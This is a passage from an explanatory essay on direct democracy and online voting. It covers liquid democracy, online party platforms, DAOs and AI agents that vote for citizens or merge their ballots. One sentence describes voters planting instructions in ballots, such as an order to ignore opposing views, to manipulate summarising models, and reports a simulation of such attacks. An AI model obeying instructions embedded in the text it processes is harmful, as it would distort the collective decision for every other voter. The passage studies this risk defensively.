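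Delegates also helped proposals pass. Members voted yes about 80% of the time when they were new, but less than half the time once they were very experienced. Since proposals typically needed two-thirds to pass, the platform might eventually have approved almost nothing without delegates. Delegated votes kept the average yes vote at about 70%. A full direct democracy could also end up approving almost nothing if its voters became more critical with practice.

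Delegates may not be this restrained in a national system, for two reasons. The party treated the results only as advice, so delegates had little to gain from abusing their power. Votes were also public, which let members check on their delegates but removed the secrecy that seems to have protected Afghan villagers from their leaders. Kling and colleagues warn that delegates who hold back now might not do so later. Many members weren't reassured and left the platform after a long argument about whether such powerful delegates were democratic.

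Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, think that critics exaggerate the danger. (Nitsche helped to develop LiquidFeedback.) They point out that a delegated vote travels along a chain only until it reaches someone who votes. If everyone has a 50% chance of voting, a vote from one step away reaches a delegate half the time, and a vote from two steps away a quarter of the time. A delegate who does vote can therefore expect to cast

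1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …

votes, which comes to about two, even at the end of a chain of 10,000 people.

This is true of long chains, but not of a popular delegate whom many people choose directly. If 10,000 people delegate directly to one person and half of them don't vote themselves, that person casts about 5,000 votes. If only 5% vote themselves, the delegate casts about 9,500, while the delegate at the end of the long chain still casts only about 20. The Pirate Party's network increasingly came to resemble the case of the popular delegate, with many ordinary members delegating directly to a few powerful ones.

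Better rules might spread votes more evenly. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes that members name several people they trust, so that the system can choose among them and avoid giving anyone too many votes. Li and Pournaras would let voters name backup delegates and would hide delegations until the count, which stops people from flocking to whoever is already popular. In their simulations, when the most popular delegates (people or software) failed, these rules reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%.

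### Does delegation improve decisions?

The argument for delegation is that it gives more votes to people who know more, but it also leaves out what everyone else knows. The following table shows the chance that a group chooses correctly between two options, assuming that voters make mistakes independently and each expert is right 80% of the time.

| Electorate | Everyone votes | One expert has all the votes | Five experts share the votes equally |
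|---|---|---|---|
| 101 voters, each 51% accurate | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| 101 voters, each 60% accurate | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| 10,001 voters, each 51% accurate | 98% | 80% | 94% |

Delegation helps the small, badly informed group a lot and makes the other two do worse. A nation could still benefit from experts, even though it is much larger than any of these groups. As we saw with Condorcet's jury theorem, voters who all follow the same news may be right only about 60% of the time, however many of them there are, in which case five experts with their own sources could do much better.

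If voters' mistakes are independent, a group decides most accurately when each person has votes in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is their chance of being right. An expert who is right 80% of the time should then have about 3.4 times as many votes as someone who is right 60% of the time, and about 35 times as many as someone who is right 51% of the time. Some Pirate delegates had more than 100 votes, which would be too many in either case.

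Theory therefore supports delegation only under certain conditions. In a review of the research, Li and Pournaras report that delegation can make decisions less accurate when a few delegates collect most of the votes, but does no harm when voters choose delegates independently and only mildly prefer the more competent ones.

People seem to delegate their votes too much. In 2022 Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues reported two experiments in which groups had to find the right answer to a question and members could delegate to people with better information. Members delegated more often than the theory recommends, and their groups did worse than both groups in which everyone voted and groups whose members could abstain but not delegate. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, argues on theoretical grounds that abstaining can work better than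 delegating, because people who know little leave the decision to others without giving any one person extra votes.

### One seat in Vallentuna

A Swedish party called Demoex (short for "democracy experiment") tried delegation and gave it up. It grew out of a school debate in Vallentuna, a Stockholm suburb of about 30,000 people. The party had no policies of its own, and its councillor promised to vote as its members did online. Any resident over 16 could join. Members rated the items on the council's agenda from 1 to 5, then debated and voted on those that averaged more than 3. This gave them some control over the agenda, though the council still chose the items.

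Demoex won one of the council's 41 seats in 2002 and held it until 2014. Over four years its members developed more than 80 proposals. They took 33 to the council, which approved six with minor changes, according to newDemocracy's *demoex sweden* (2013). Members stopped delegating their votes partly because the supplier of their voting software went bankrupt in 2004. The main reason was that delegation in small groups concentrated power unhealthily, according to *History*, published by Direktdemokraterna, the party Demoex later joined.

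Demoex is a small counterexample to Michels, since its members noticed that power was concentrating and changed the rules. But it was an easy case, because forty other councillors ran the town. Nobody had much to gain by taking over Demoex, and its members never had to balance a budget.

### The Five Star Movement

Members of Italy's Five Star Movement had far more at stake. The comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded the party in 2009. In 2018 it won the most votes in the national election and entered government. Members voted online to choose candidates, expel members of parliament and approve coalitions. From 2016 they voted on a platform named after the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote that citizens with a parliament are free only on election day.

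Deseriis and Vittori (2019), in *The Impact of Online Participation Platforms on the Internal Democracy*, counted 79 national ballots between December 2012 and November 2018. Turnout was 64% in the first ballot and averaged 14.7% in 2017. Membership more than quadrupled over those five years, from 31,000 to 135,000, but the number of voters hardly grew and passed 45,000 only twice. Turnout was especially low in ballots on the party's policies, averaging 13%.

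These percentages overstate the decline. Joining was free and nobody had to resign, so the lists included many people who had lost interest long before. The Spanish party Podemos, which also held online votes, began a separate count of active members, meaning those who had used its platform in the past year. In 2018 it asked members whether two of its leaders should resign for buying an expensive house, and 75% of active members voted. But even active members often ignored less dramatic questions, and average turnout among all Podemos members was 26%.

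Voting from home therefore didn't produce high turnout by itself. Members turned out to choose the party's leaders and allies but mostly ignored the details of policy, which would be most of what people voted on in a full direct democracy.

Party leaders kept control of the agenda, as Michels would have expected. In the Five Star Movement, only the political head or the guarantor, a post Grillo held for life, could call an online vote. A third of the members could in principle call an assembly, but the platform gave them no way to contact each other, while the political head could write to everyone. When the party asked members to expel dissident members of parliament, it published the case for expulsion on its website but not the dissidents' side.

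Gerbaudo (2019, *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?*) found that Five Star members had voted against their leaders' position in only two of more than 40 referendums, both in 2014. Podemos members had never done so. Members can agree with their leaders without being manipulated, because people who join a party tend to like its leaders. But some Five Star votes are hard to explain this way. In 2014, 78% of those voting chose to join a Eurosceptic group in the European Parliament. In 2017, 78.5% agreed to Grillo's proposal to move to a strongly pro-European group, which then turned them down. In 2018, 94% approved a coalition with the right-wing League, and in 2019, 79% approved one with the League's centre-left opponents.

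Members seem to have followed their leaders in these reversals, so party policy was only as stable as the leaders' plans. The reversals aren't majority cycles, because members weren't choosing among the same options in a different order.

Podemos let members put their own proposals to a binding vote, but only if 10% of members supported them. In 2015 this meant about 38,000 people, more than twice the 15,264 who had helped choose policies for that year's manifesto. No member's initiative had passed in more than four years, and someone who helped set up the system told Gerbaudo that the leadership had set the threshold too high because it feared losing control.

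The Five Star Movement also found that whoever owns a voting platform has power over the voters. Its platform, Rousseau, belonged to an association led by Casaleggio's son Davide, who held no party office. The party and the association fell out in 2021, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Rousseau* quotes a report that the split disrupted the party's internal processes for two months. *To Be or Not to Be 'Rousseauian'* (Giacomini, 2022) describes how the party then rewrote its rules to look more like a traditional party and moved to a platform with fewer functions. Interviews in *Beyond digital populism* suggest that experience had also made the party's activists warier of direct democracy.

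Members have since removed Grillo himself, voting in late 2024 to abolish his post of guarantor. He demanded a second ballot, in which 81% voted for abolition on a turnout of 65%, according to Gagliardi's *M5s, encore vote on statute*. Reuters reports that the proposal came from the party's new leader, Giuseppe Conte, so the result is weak evidence against Michels's law. In October 2025 members re-elected Conte with 89% of the vote. The party's rules had excluded all 76 others who put themselves forward, according to Particle.news' *Conte Reconfirmed as Five Star Movement Leader With 89.3% in Online Vote*.

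### Votes that people can buy

Decentralised autonomous organisations try to do without a central owner. They keep their rules and money on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Members vote on proposals, and when one passes, software can change the rules or move the money without anyone's permission. In most of them, each digital token carries one vote and people can buy and sell the tokens, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes.

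Few people vote, and a handful usually have control. As Strnad reports, Feichtinger and colleagues examined 21 of these organisations in 2023 and found that in 17 of them, fewer than ten token holders or delegates could together outvote everyone else. Small holders have as little reason to study a proposal as voters in California do. Many also own tokens in dozens of organisations as an investment and can't keep up with them all.

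Letting people buy votes creates another danger. In April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, an organisation that issued a digital currency. The attacker borrowed enough money to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's funds, and repaid the loan, all within seconds. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. A two-thirds requirement would make a takeover much harder in a country, but it gave Beanstalk no protection against someone who could borrow the money for that many votes. Counting only tokens that people had held for some time, or requiring a delay between a vote and its taking effect, would have stopped this attack.

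Slower takeovers are possible too. Li and Pournaras mention the Steem blockchain, where a hostile takeover removed all the leading elected operators at the same time, and Arbitrum, where people can openly buy delegated votes on individual proposals.

To judge what these failures mean for a country, we can ask whether they would still happen if each person had one vote and couldn't sell it. Beanstalk's failure wouldn't happen, because nobody could briefly borrow the votes of 20 million citizens. Low turnout would, since it also occurred in the Pirate Party and the Five Star Movement, where members couldn't buy extra votes. Equal votes would stop rich people from starting with more votes, as they can with tokens, but votes could still become concentrated through delegation. Pirate Party members started with one vote each and still delegated hundreds to a few people. If delegations are public,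 vote selling could also return, because a buyer can check that the seller has delegated as agreed.

Some of these organisations have suspended or abolished voting. In June 2025 Jupiter, a cryptocurrency exchange, suspended its votes for the rest of the year, saying that the process had caused distrust. In the same month, holders of a token called ApeCoin voted to dissolve their organisation and hand its work to a company. Voters can therefore choose to abolish their own power without the terror that preceded the Athenian vote of 411 BC. But the choice was much easier for ApeCoin holders than it would be for a nation's citizens, because a token holder who dislikes the new management can sell and leave.

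### Nepal's vote on Discord

In September 2025 an online vote helped choose Nepal's leader. Protests against corruption and a social media ban had forced the prime minister to resign, and the protesters, most of them young, had no official leader. Thousands of them used Discord, a chat app popular with gamers, to debate what to do next.

The main group had more than 100,000 members, and anyone with a Discord account could join and vote in its polls. Nobody checked whether voters were Nepali citizens or adults, or whether they had more than one account. About 7,700 people voted in the final poll, fewer than one for every 2,000 registered voters in Nepal. About half chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice.

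The poll had no legal force, but it mattered because the president and the head of the army were already negotiating with protesters and needed a candidate the crowds would accept. On 12 September the president appointed Karki interim prime minister and dissolved parliament, with an election to follow in March 2026. Karki's reputation for fighting corruption probably helped as much as the number of votes. If the president and the army had refused her, the people who voted on Discord could have put her in office only by protesting again.

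## Proposals to let software read, summarise or vote for citizens

Members of the online parties could vote from home in minutes, but most of them still ignored most ballots. In *Augmented Democracy*, a page of answers about his proposal for voting software, César Hidalgo blames a shortage of time and attention. He notes that Madrid residents could vote on how to spend €30 million of public money, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes.

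The earlier estimate of 200 hours a year for reading laws that pass is too low, because a careful voter would also have to read the bills that fail and weigh the arguments for and against each bill. Suppose a parliament handles 500 bills a year, each 20 pages long. Suppose also that a page takes three minutes to read and that studying the arguments on both sides takes two hours per bill.

| What the citizen does | Time per bill | Time per year |
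|---|---|---|
| Reads the bill and studies the arguments | 3 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Reads the bill | 1 hour | 500 hours |
| Reads a one-page summary | 3 minutes | 25 hours |
| Checks how a software agent plans to vote | 10 seconds | 1.4 hours |

A careful citizen would spend 29 hours a week on 500 bills a year, on top of a job. With only 125 bills, about the number of acts the Swiss parliament passes in a year, it would take seven hours a week. Someone willing to give politics half an hour a week would only have time to read the summaries of the 500 bills.

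Software could save this time by voting for each citizen, or by merging what citizens write into one text. It could also help people discuss a question before they vote on it themselves, though that saves much less time.

### Agents that vote from known preferences

In 2018 Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a "digital twin", a software agent that predicts how its owner would vote. The owner answers questionnaires and can let the agent see what they read and buy. The agent compares this information with the text of a bill and makes a prediction, which the owner can correct. Owners choose the prediction software in an open market and can switch at any time. Hidalgo thought the software of the time couldn't yet make competent twins, but he wanted people to learn from unofficial, non-binding experiments.

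Language models soon made a test possible. The first test used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now outdated. Gudiño-Rosero, who published the study in 2024 with Hidalgo and another colleague, describes it in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.

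Four of the models were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In most comparisons they also beat the rule that left-wing people prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and conservatives prefer the conservative's. They were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a degree than for those with one. A real agent would probably do better, since it could draw on its owner's earlier choices. But an agent that was right 75% of the time would still cast about 125 wrong votes on 500 bills.

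Newer models have done better on an easier question. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Llama on the profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted for one of the two main candidates in 2020. From profiles that included each person's ideology, both models named the right candidate about 85% of the time. But the election was over long before Claude was trained, and an agent would have to vote on bills that nobody had voted on before.

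### Errors that point the same way

An agent's mistakes matter less if they cancel out across the electorate. Suppose 55% of citizens support a law, and compare two kinds of software.

| | Right about supporters | Right about opponents | Right overall | Recorded yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes equally likely on both sides | 75% | 75% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Mistakes lean towards no | 70% | 85% | 77% | 45.3% |

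The law passes with the less accurate software and fails with the more accurate software. A larger electorate doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason it didn't help in the jury theorem example, where the voters all followed misleading news.

Qi and colleagues found that real models make lopsided mistakes. In the 2020 data, Claude put the Democratic share among men 10.6 points too low and the share among women 3.5 points too high, which made the gap between men and women about three times its real size. It also underestimated Democratic support among voters with at most a high school education in all three elections they examined. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar exaggeration in software copies of people, which linked conservatism to opposition to price regulation more strongly than the people themselves did. Such an agent would poorly represent a conservative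 who favours rent control.

Most of the obvious remedies didn't work. Asking Claude five times made no difference, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial community doubled its largest racial error in 2020. Leaving gender or education out of the profile made Claude's results fairer, but leaving out race made them less fair.

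Changing the software could also reverse a decision while opinion stays the same, which is instability in the first sense. In data on the 2012 election, Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by 2.6 points and Llama's by 8.3. Switching every voter from one model to the other would have moved the result by at least 5.7 points.

Models can have political leanings that are hard to check in advance. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), nine models read the official booklets for 48 Swiss national votes and cast a vote on each. They leaned left on a standard political questionnaire but clustered around the centre on the real proposals. An official who approved voting software based on a questionnaire could therefore misjudge its leanings.

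In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a model's advice with a formula that matches voters to parties using experts' ratings of the parties. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. The model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the formula did and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke. Still, the model's advice most helped people with little education or interest in politics to find a party that shared their views. These people would also gain the most from a good agent.

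Hidalgo proposes to limit bias through an open market, in which citizens could drop a biased agent and no single company would control the vote. This works only if different agents make different mistakes. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a live platform where agents interview their owners, remember the answers and then join discussions on their behalf. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their owners were very similar, and in one discussion 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions from agents that people ran on outside systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar to each other.

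Voting rules may limit the harm when software votes wrongly on a citizen's behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports simulations in which more than 50,000 artificial voters replaced people who had abstained, in 363 scenarios drawn from local budget votes and national elections. The artificial voters' mistakes changed the results less under voting methods designed for fairness than under ordinary majority rule. Such methods may help a city choose among 30 projects, but there is less scope to use them in a yes-or-no vote on a single law.

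### Merging ballots into one text

A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, proposes that citizens write freely about what concerns them and that a language model merge their ballots into one "Collective Views" document. The post estimates that a person needs five hours to combine a hundred views. At that rate, 30 million ballots would take 1.5 million hours, or about 800 people working full time for a year. The post predicts that software will merge millions of ballots in an hour.

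Some readers objected that people know what troubles them but often don't know how to fix it. The author replied that software could separate a complaint, such as the cost of living, from a doubtful remedy, such as a tax cut. But someone would then have to decide which parts of each ballot to count, and a voter who wanted the tax cut itself might find it missing from the final text.

Nobody has tried this on an electorate, but Google DeepMind has built a system that does it for small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how this "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works:

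1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports the results of the main experiments, which date from 2023. The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, but only in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine but not in groups that had no mediator.

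These groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement acceptable to thousands of people might have very little content, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected what they wrote. Low and colleagues found a similar lack of content even on their small platform. Agents most readily recognised vague statements as their own, and statements lost support when they included the kind of specifics a law needs, such as an actor or a deadline.

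To include more people, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge the statements of ten tables at a time, and then merge the ten results. People could read the text at every stage and see where their view was left out. An electorate of 30 million would need eight stages.

This arrangement would give power to whoever assigned the seats. Suppose that each statement simply followed the majority at its table. A group would need six people at each of six tables to win one cluster, and six clusters to win the whole vote, which is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 people out of 1,000. Assigning seats at random would prevent most of this, and a machine that looked for common ground might still take account of the other four people at each table. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*,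 cite research showing that summaries by language models under-represent minorities and change with the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minorities more weight than was proportionate to their numbers after its round of criticism.

A citizen could also interfere by writing a ballot that contains an instruction to the software, such as an order to ignore opposing views. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks using data from a British experiment and found that models trained to reason resisted them better.

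### Help with discussion before an ordinary vote

Enríquez and colleagues want software to take no part in the decision. In their design, citizens state their views, think them over, exchange arguments and reach their own conclusions, after which an ordinary vote could follow. The software translates, shows how opinion is divided, picks out comments worth answering and prompts people to explain their reasons.

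Some trials have been encouraging. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, a model that only asked people questions about their own arguments made extreme positions less common. In a 2023 study, suggestions for rephrasing messages improved conversations between political opponents without changing their policy views. Software can therefore improve a discussion without producing agreement, and some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an objection by Volpe, who argues that building a system to find consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Volpe also points out that Habermas didn't argue that deliberation should aim at consensus.

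People may not want the help. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans that found they were less willing to join a discussion if software ran it. Time is a bigger obstacle. A session with the Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes per question, so 500 bills a year would take each participant 125 hours, not counting time to read the bills. A nation could use it for its most important votes but not for all its laws.

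### How large the tests were

| What researchers tested | How many people | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting votes for president | 10,912, in three elections | Answered a survey |
| Predicting choices between policies | 267 | Chose between pairs of proposals |
| Agents that speak for their owners | 746 | Divided a budget, each alongside four simulated people |
| Agents on a live platform | 159 agents | Let the agents join 140 discussions |
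| Merged statements | 5,734 | Discussed public issues in groups of up to five |

These tests show that the software can perform each task in a small or artificial setting. But none of them made a law or spent public money, and participants had little reason to cheat.

### Views that nobody forms

At the Vermont meeting about the covered bridge, voters changed their minds twice as they heard the prices. Software agents would have voted according to what their owners thought beforehand. If the owners had never considered a subject, they might have no opinion to predict, and the agent would have to guess from what similar people think. Hidalgo replies that agents' votes could start a public debate instead of replacing it. That is plausible while the votes are unofficial, but citizens have less reason to join the debate once the votes make law.

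The best evidence on this comes from *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 746 American participants divided three budgets among competing priorities. For one budget, they joined a group discussion in which all the other members were software. For another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a group of the same kind. For the third, a single model interviewed them and decided alone.

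Participants changed their own preferred budget by an average of 15.4 percentage points after speaking for themselves and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. Sending an agent therefore didn't stop people from reconsidering. But some of the change may have occurred simply because people were asked the same question twice, and the experiment had no comparison group that only answered twice. The agent also interviewed its owner about each topic, which would take far too long for 500 bills.

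Most participants preferred to take part themselves. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they did, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single model. They split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among real people.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents moved the budget closer to their owner's wishes if the owner told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Citizens who learned this would gain power over those who hadn't, even though each citizen still had one agent.

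### Whether this is still direct democracy

Software-assisted discussion followed by an ordinary vote is clearly still direct democracy. A text merged by software qualifies only if citizens vote on it before it becomes law.

An agent that votes without asking its user is a representative. It is more accountable than a member of parliament because it serves only one person, who can overrule it, and it can't collect other people's votes as a Pirate Party delegate could. But if one company's model ran ten million agents, that company would have more influence than any Pirate delegate ever had. Hidalgo accepts that his system could be more or less direct, and points out that if every agent copied the local representative's vote, the result would be the same as today's representative democracy.

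The right to overrule an agent does little for people who don't use it. On Low and colleagues' platform, only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion that their agent had submitted, despite weekly reminders. Requiring citizens to confirm every vote would keep the final decision with them and take ten seconds per bill. That is enough time to notice a surprising vote, but not to find out whether the agent has understood the bill. Confirming every vote would also become impractical if agents voted much more often. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop*, imagined a device that votes in its owner's name thousands of times a day. At ten seconds each, confirming even a thousand votes would take almost three hours.

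## Predicting an untried arrangement from a model of behaviour

A researcher can ask a voting agent's owner whether the agent predicted them correctly, but nobody can check a forecast about full direct democracy that way. However, people have sometimes written down what they expected of other arrangements before anyone had used them.

### A railway that nobody had ridden

In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called BART. Officials forecast that it would carry about 15% of trips to work. The economist Daniel McFadden predicted 6.3%. In 1975, with the trains running, the actual share was 6.2%.

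McFadden explains in Access Magazine why the usual method couldn't forecast travel on a new railway. Planners divided a city into zones and assumed that more people travel between two zones if the zones are large and the journey is quick. That works for tracking existing traffic, but not for predicting who would switch to a train. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, recording details such as how far each one lived from a bus stop and how long they had to wait. The team used the travellers' existing choices to estimate how much time and money mattered to them, then applied those estimates to the new railway, BART.

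The model gives each way of travelling a score, *V*, which falls as the journey gets slower or dearer. The chance that a traveller picks option *i* is

e^*V*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of e^*V* over all the options)

Suppose we estimate from people's choices between car and bus that each extra minute lowers an option's score by 0.05 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.40. The model makes the following predictions for one route, using invented figures.

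| | Minutes | Cost | Score | Share before the railway | Share after it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 25 | $2 | −2.05 | 79% | 61% |
| Bus | 60 | $1 | −3.40 | 21% | 16% |
| Train | 45 | $2 | −3.05 | – | 23% |

The model can make predictions about a train even though nobody on this route has ever taken one, because it represents the train as a new combination of minutes and dollars.

McFadden admits that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so they underestimated how much BART would depend on people driving or taking a bus to the station. They also overestimated how many people would use buses once the trains were running. The formula may have caused this last mistake. In the table, the train takes 23% of the car users and 23% of the bus users, because adding an option never changes the ratio between the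 others. Real trains are more like buses than cars, so they probably take a larger share of bus users than of car users. By luck, McFadden's errors seem to have largely cancelled out in the total.

Most rail forecasts have done much worse. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of all ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation. On average, forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65%. When the federal government first paid for such projects, it ranked them by predicted riders per dollar, so cities had a good reason to be optimistic. Planners also misjudged BART itself, even with experience of the system. In 1995 they expected 16,500 weekday riders at the new Millbrae station, but fourteen years after it opened it had 7,000 (Dawid, 2017, *Why was BART's Ridership Forecast for Millbrae Station So Wildly Off-Base?*).

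### Auctions designed from theory

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, used to hold hearings to decide who could use which radio frequencies. The hearings were slow, so it tried lotteries and received more than 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, the commission began in 1994 to sell licences in a new kind of auction, based on a model that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson had developed with Preston McAfee. Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 economics prize for their work on auctions (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020*).

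The economist Cramton, who advised both governments and bidders, explains the design in *Spectrum Auctions* (2002). All the licences are on sale at once. In each round, companies can raise the bid on any licence, and the auction ends when a round passes without a new bid. In theory, companies learn more about what a licence is worth by seeing their rivals' bids, so they can bid higher with less fear of overpaying. They can also switch to a similar licence if the first one gets too expensive. Switzerland instead sold three licences one after another in March 2000. The first two sold for 121 million and 134 million francs. The third covered twice as much of the spectrum and sold for 55 million francs.

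Theory couldn't settle every question, such as whether companies should be able to bid for several licences as a package. Cramton imagines an auction of two adjacent parking spaces. A driver with a trailer needs both and would pay $100 for the pair, while a driver without one would pay $75 for either. If each space needs a separate bid, the driver with the trailer would have to spend about $150 to win both, which is more than the pair is worth to that driver. Package bids solve this problem but create another. Suppose a third driver, also without a trailer, would pay $40 for a space. The two drivers without trailers value the spaces at $115 in total, but they may lose to a package bid of $90 because each waits for the other to raise the bid. Theory showed that either rule could fail, but not which failure would be more common. The FCC decided against package bids in its early auctions.

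Before the first sale, experimenters at Caltech tested the design with people in a laboratory, and several large bidders ran their own tests. The FCC then tried the auction on a simpler, cheaper class of licence. By February 2001 it had held 33 auctions and raised more than $40 billion. Cramton calls them a tremendous success. Similar licences sold for similar prices, although nobody can directly observe whether each went to the company that valued it most.

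The economists were better at designing the auction than anyone was at predicting its revenue. *Auctioning the Airwaves* reports that, before the sales, the Congressional Budget Office expected them to raise between $1.3 billion and $5.7 billion, and the Office of Management and Budget expected $12.6 billion.

Bidders also found ways around the rules, for example by using their bids to signal to rivals which licences they wanted. Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design* quotes the experimental economists Porter and Smith, who say that this behaviour surprised the FCC, although people had often done the same in laboratories. The FCC kept changing its rules in response. Mapping Ignorance's *Economics and the success of the spectrum auctions* describes a worse result in Switzerland in 2000, where the four largest firms used the auction's rules to push out the others and share the market, and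 the government tried too late to stop the sale.

The American success therefore required laboratory tests, a cheap first sale and years of repairs, as well as a good theory.

### When new rules change behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why forecasts of new policies fail. Economists at the time used models fitted to past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas pointed out that the data recorded how people had behaved under the old policy. Once people understand the new one, they may behave differently, in which case the patterns in the data will no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

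An Australian auction of satellite television licences shows how a forecast based on past behaviour can fail when the rules change. In an ordinary auction the winner has to pay, so a company has little reason to bid more than it thinks a licence is worth. A forecaster who had studied only ordinary auctions might have expected Australia to collect the highest bids. The companies wanted cheap licences as much as ever, but Australia didn't ask for deposits, so a bid didn't commit them to anything. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* describes how companies submitted many bids and then withdrew the high ones. The price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million, and another from A$177 million to A$77 million.

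Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what limits them, rather than what they usually do. McFadden's model did something like this when it predicted train journeys from the value people put on time and money. This approach works only if those values stay the same under the new arrangement. McFadden says that people's perceptions depend on context and are sometimes volatile, particularly when the options are unfamiliar.

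The Lucas critique is a problem for predicting full direct democracy from Swiss voting figures. Swiss voters reject most initiatives, but they know that if they vote no, parliament can still deal with the problem, as it did after they rejected the first law on electronic identity. Without a parliament, a no vote might leave the problem unsolved for years, so voters might well say yes more often. It's easy to guess the direction of the change, but we can't get its size from the Swiss figures.

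### A tournament for social scientists

McFadden's forecast is famous partly because it came true. Judging forecasting fairly requires collecting predictions in advance and counting the failures too. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) did this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*.

Grossmann and colleagues gave teams of social scientists several years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams chose which measures to forecast and could use any method. The researchers compared their forecasts with those from three simple rules: expect the historical average, expect small random changes like those in the past, or extend the past trend in a straight line.

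| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Data supplied up to | March 2020 | September 2020 |
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Measures on which the teams beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the social scientists were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. Politics was among the hardest subjects to predict, even though the figures on party support came from several reliable national polls. In the second tournament, the teams' errors on polarisation were about twice as large as those of a straight-line forecast.

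About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone. Teams that also used past data did better, as did those with simpler models or members who had published research on the subject. Grossmann and colleagues found no link between a team's confidence and its accuracy.

The pandemic partly explains the teams' errors. It disrupted many of the trends, and errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the last six. But abolishing a parliament would also be a great shock to politics. The teams' task was also easier in one respect than forecasting full direct democracy, because American institutions stayed the same throughout.

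Theory sometimes does better than this. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* used a theory to forecast American opinion in 2021 on 60 questions. The forecasts beat the benchmark the researchers had chosen beforehand, with an average squared error of 29.7 compared with 32.7. Extending past trends did equally well, with an error of 29.7, but that method can't be used for full direct democracy because there are no past trends to extend.

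### Distance from the societies we know

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that we know less about a social arrangement the more it differs from our own. He was objecting to the idea that reformers should choose a perfectly just society and work towards it, but much of his argument also applies to predicting stability.

Gaus imagines a society that must decide four things: which public goods to supply, which private goods to supply, what people earn and who gets which job. It can leave each decision to the market, to officials or to a vote, so there are 81 possible societies. At present, officials decide on public goods and the market decides the rest. Some reformers score this society at 50 for justice. Their ideal, which they score at 100, would leave private goods to the market and put everything else to a vote.

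Letting people vote on public goods is the obvious first step, but it might lower the score to 40 if the rich can dominate the vote. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60, but would make the society less like the ideal. To decide whether the drop to 40 is worth accepting, the reformers need to know how well the ideal would work, which is the society they know least about.

Untried arrangements are hard to predict because institutions affect one another, so we can't test each one separately and add up the results. Gaus therefore thinks that our reliable knowledge covers only "our current neighborhood", meaning societies much like ours.

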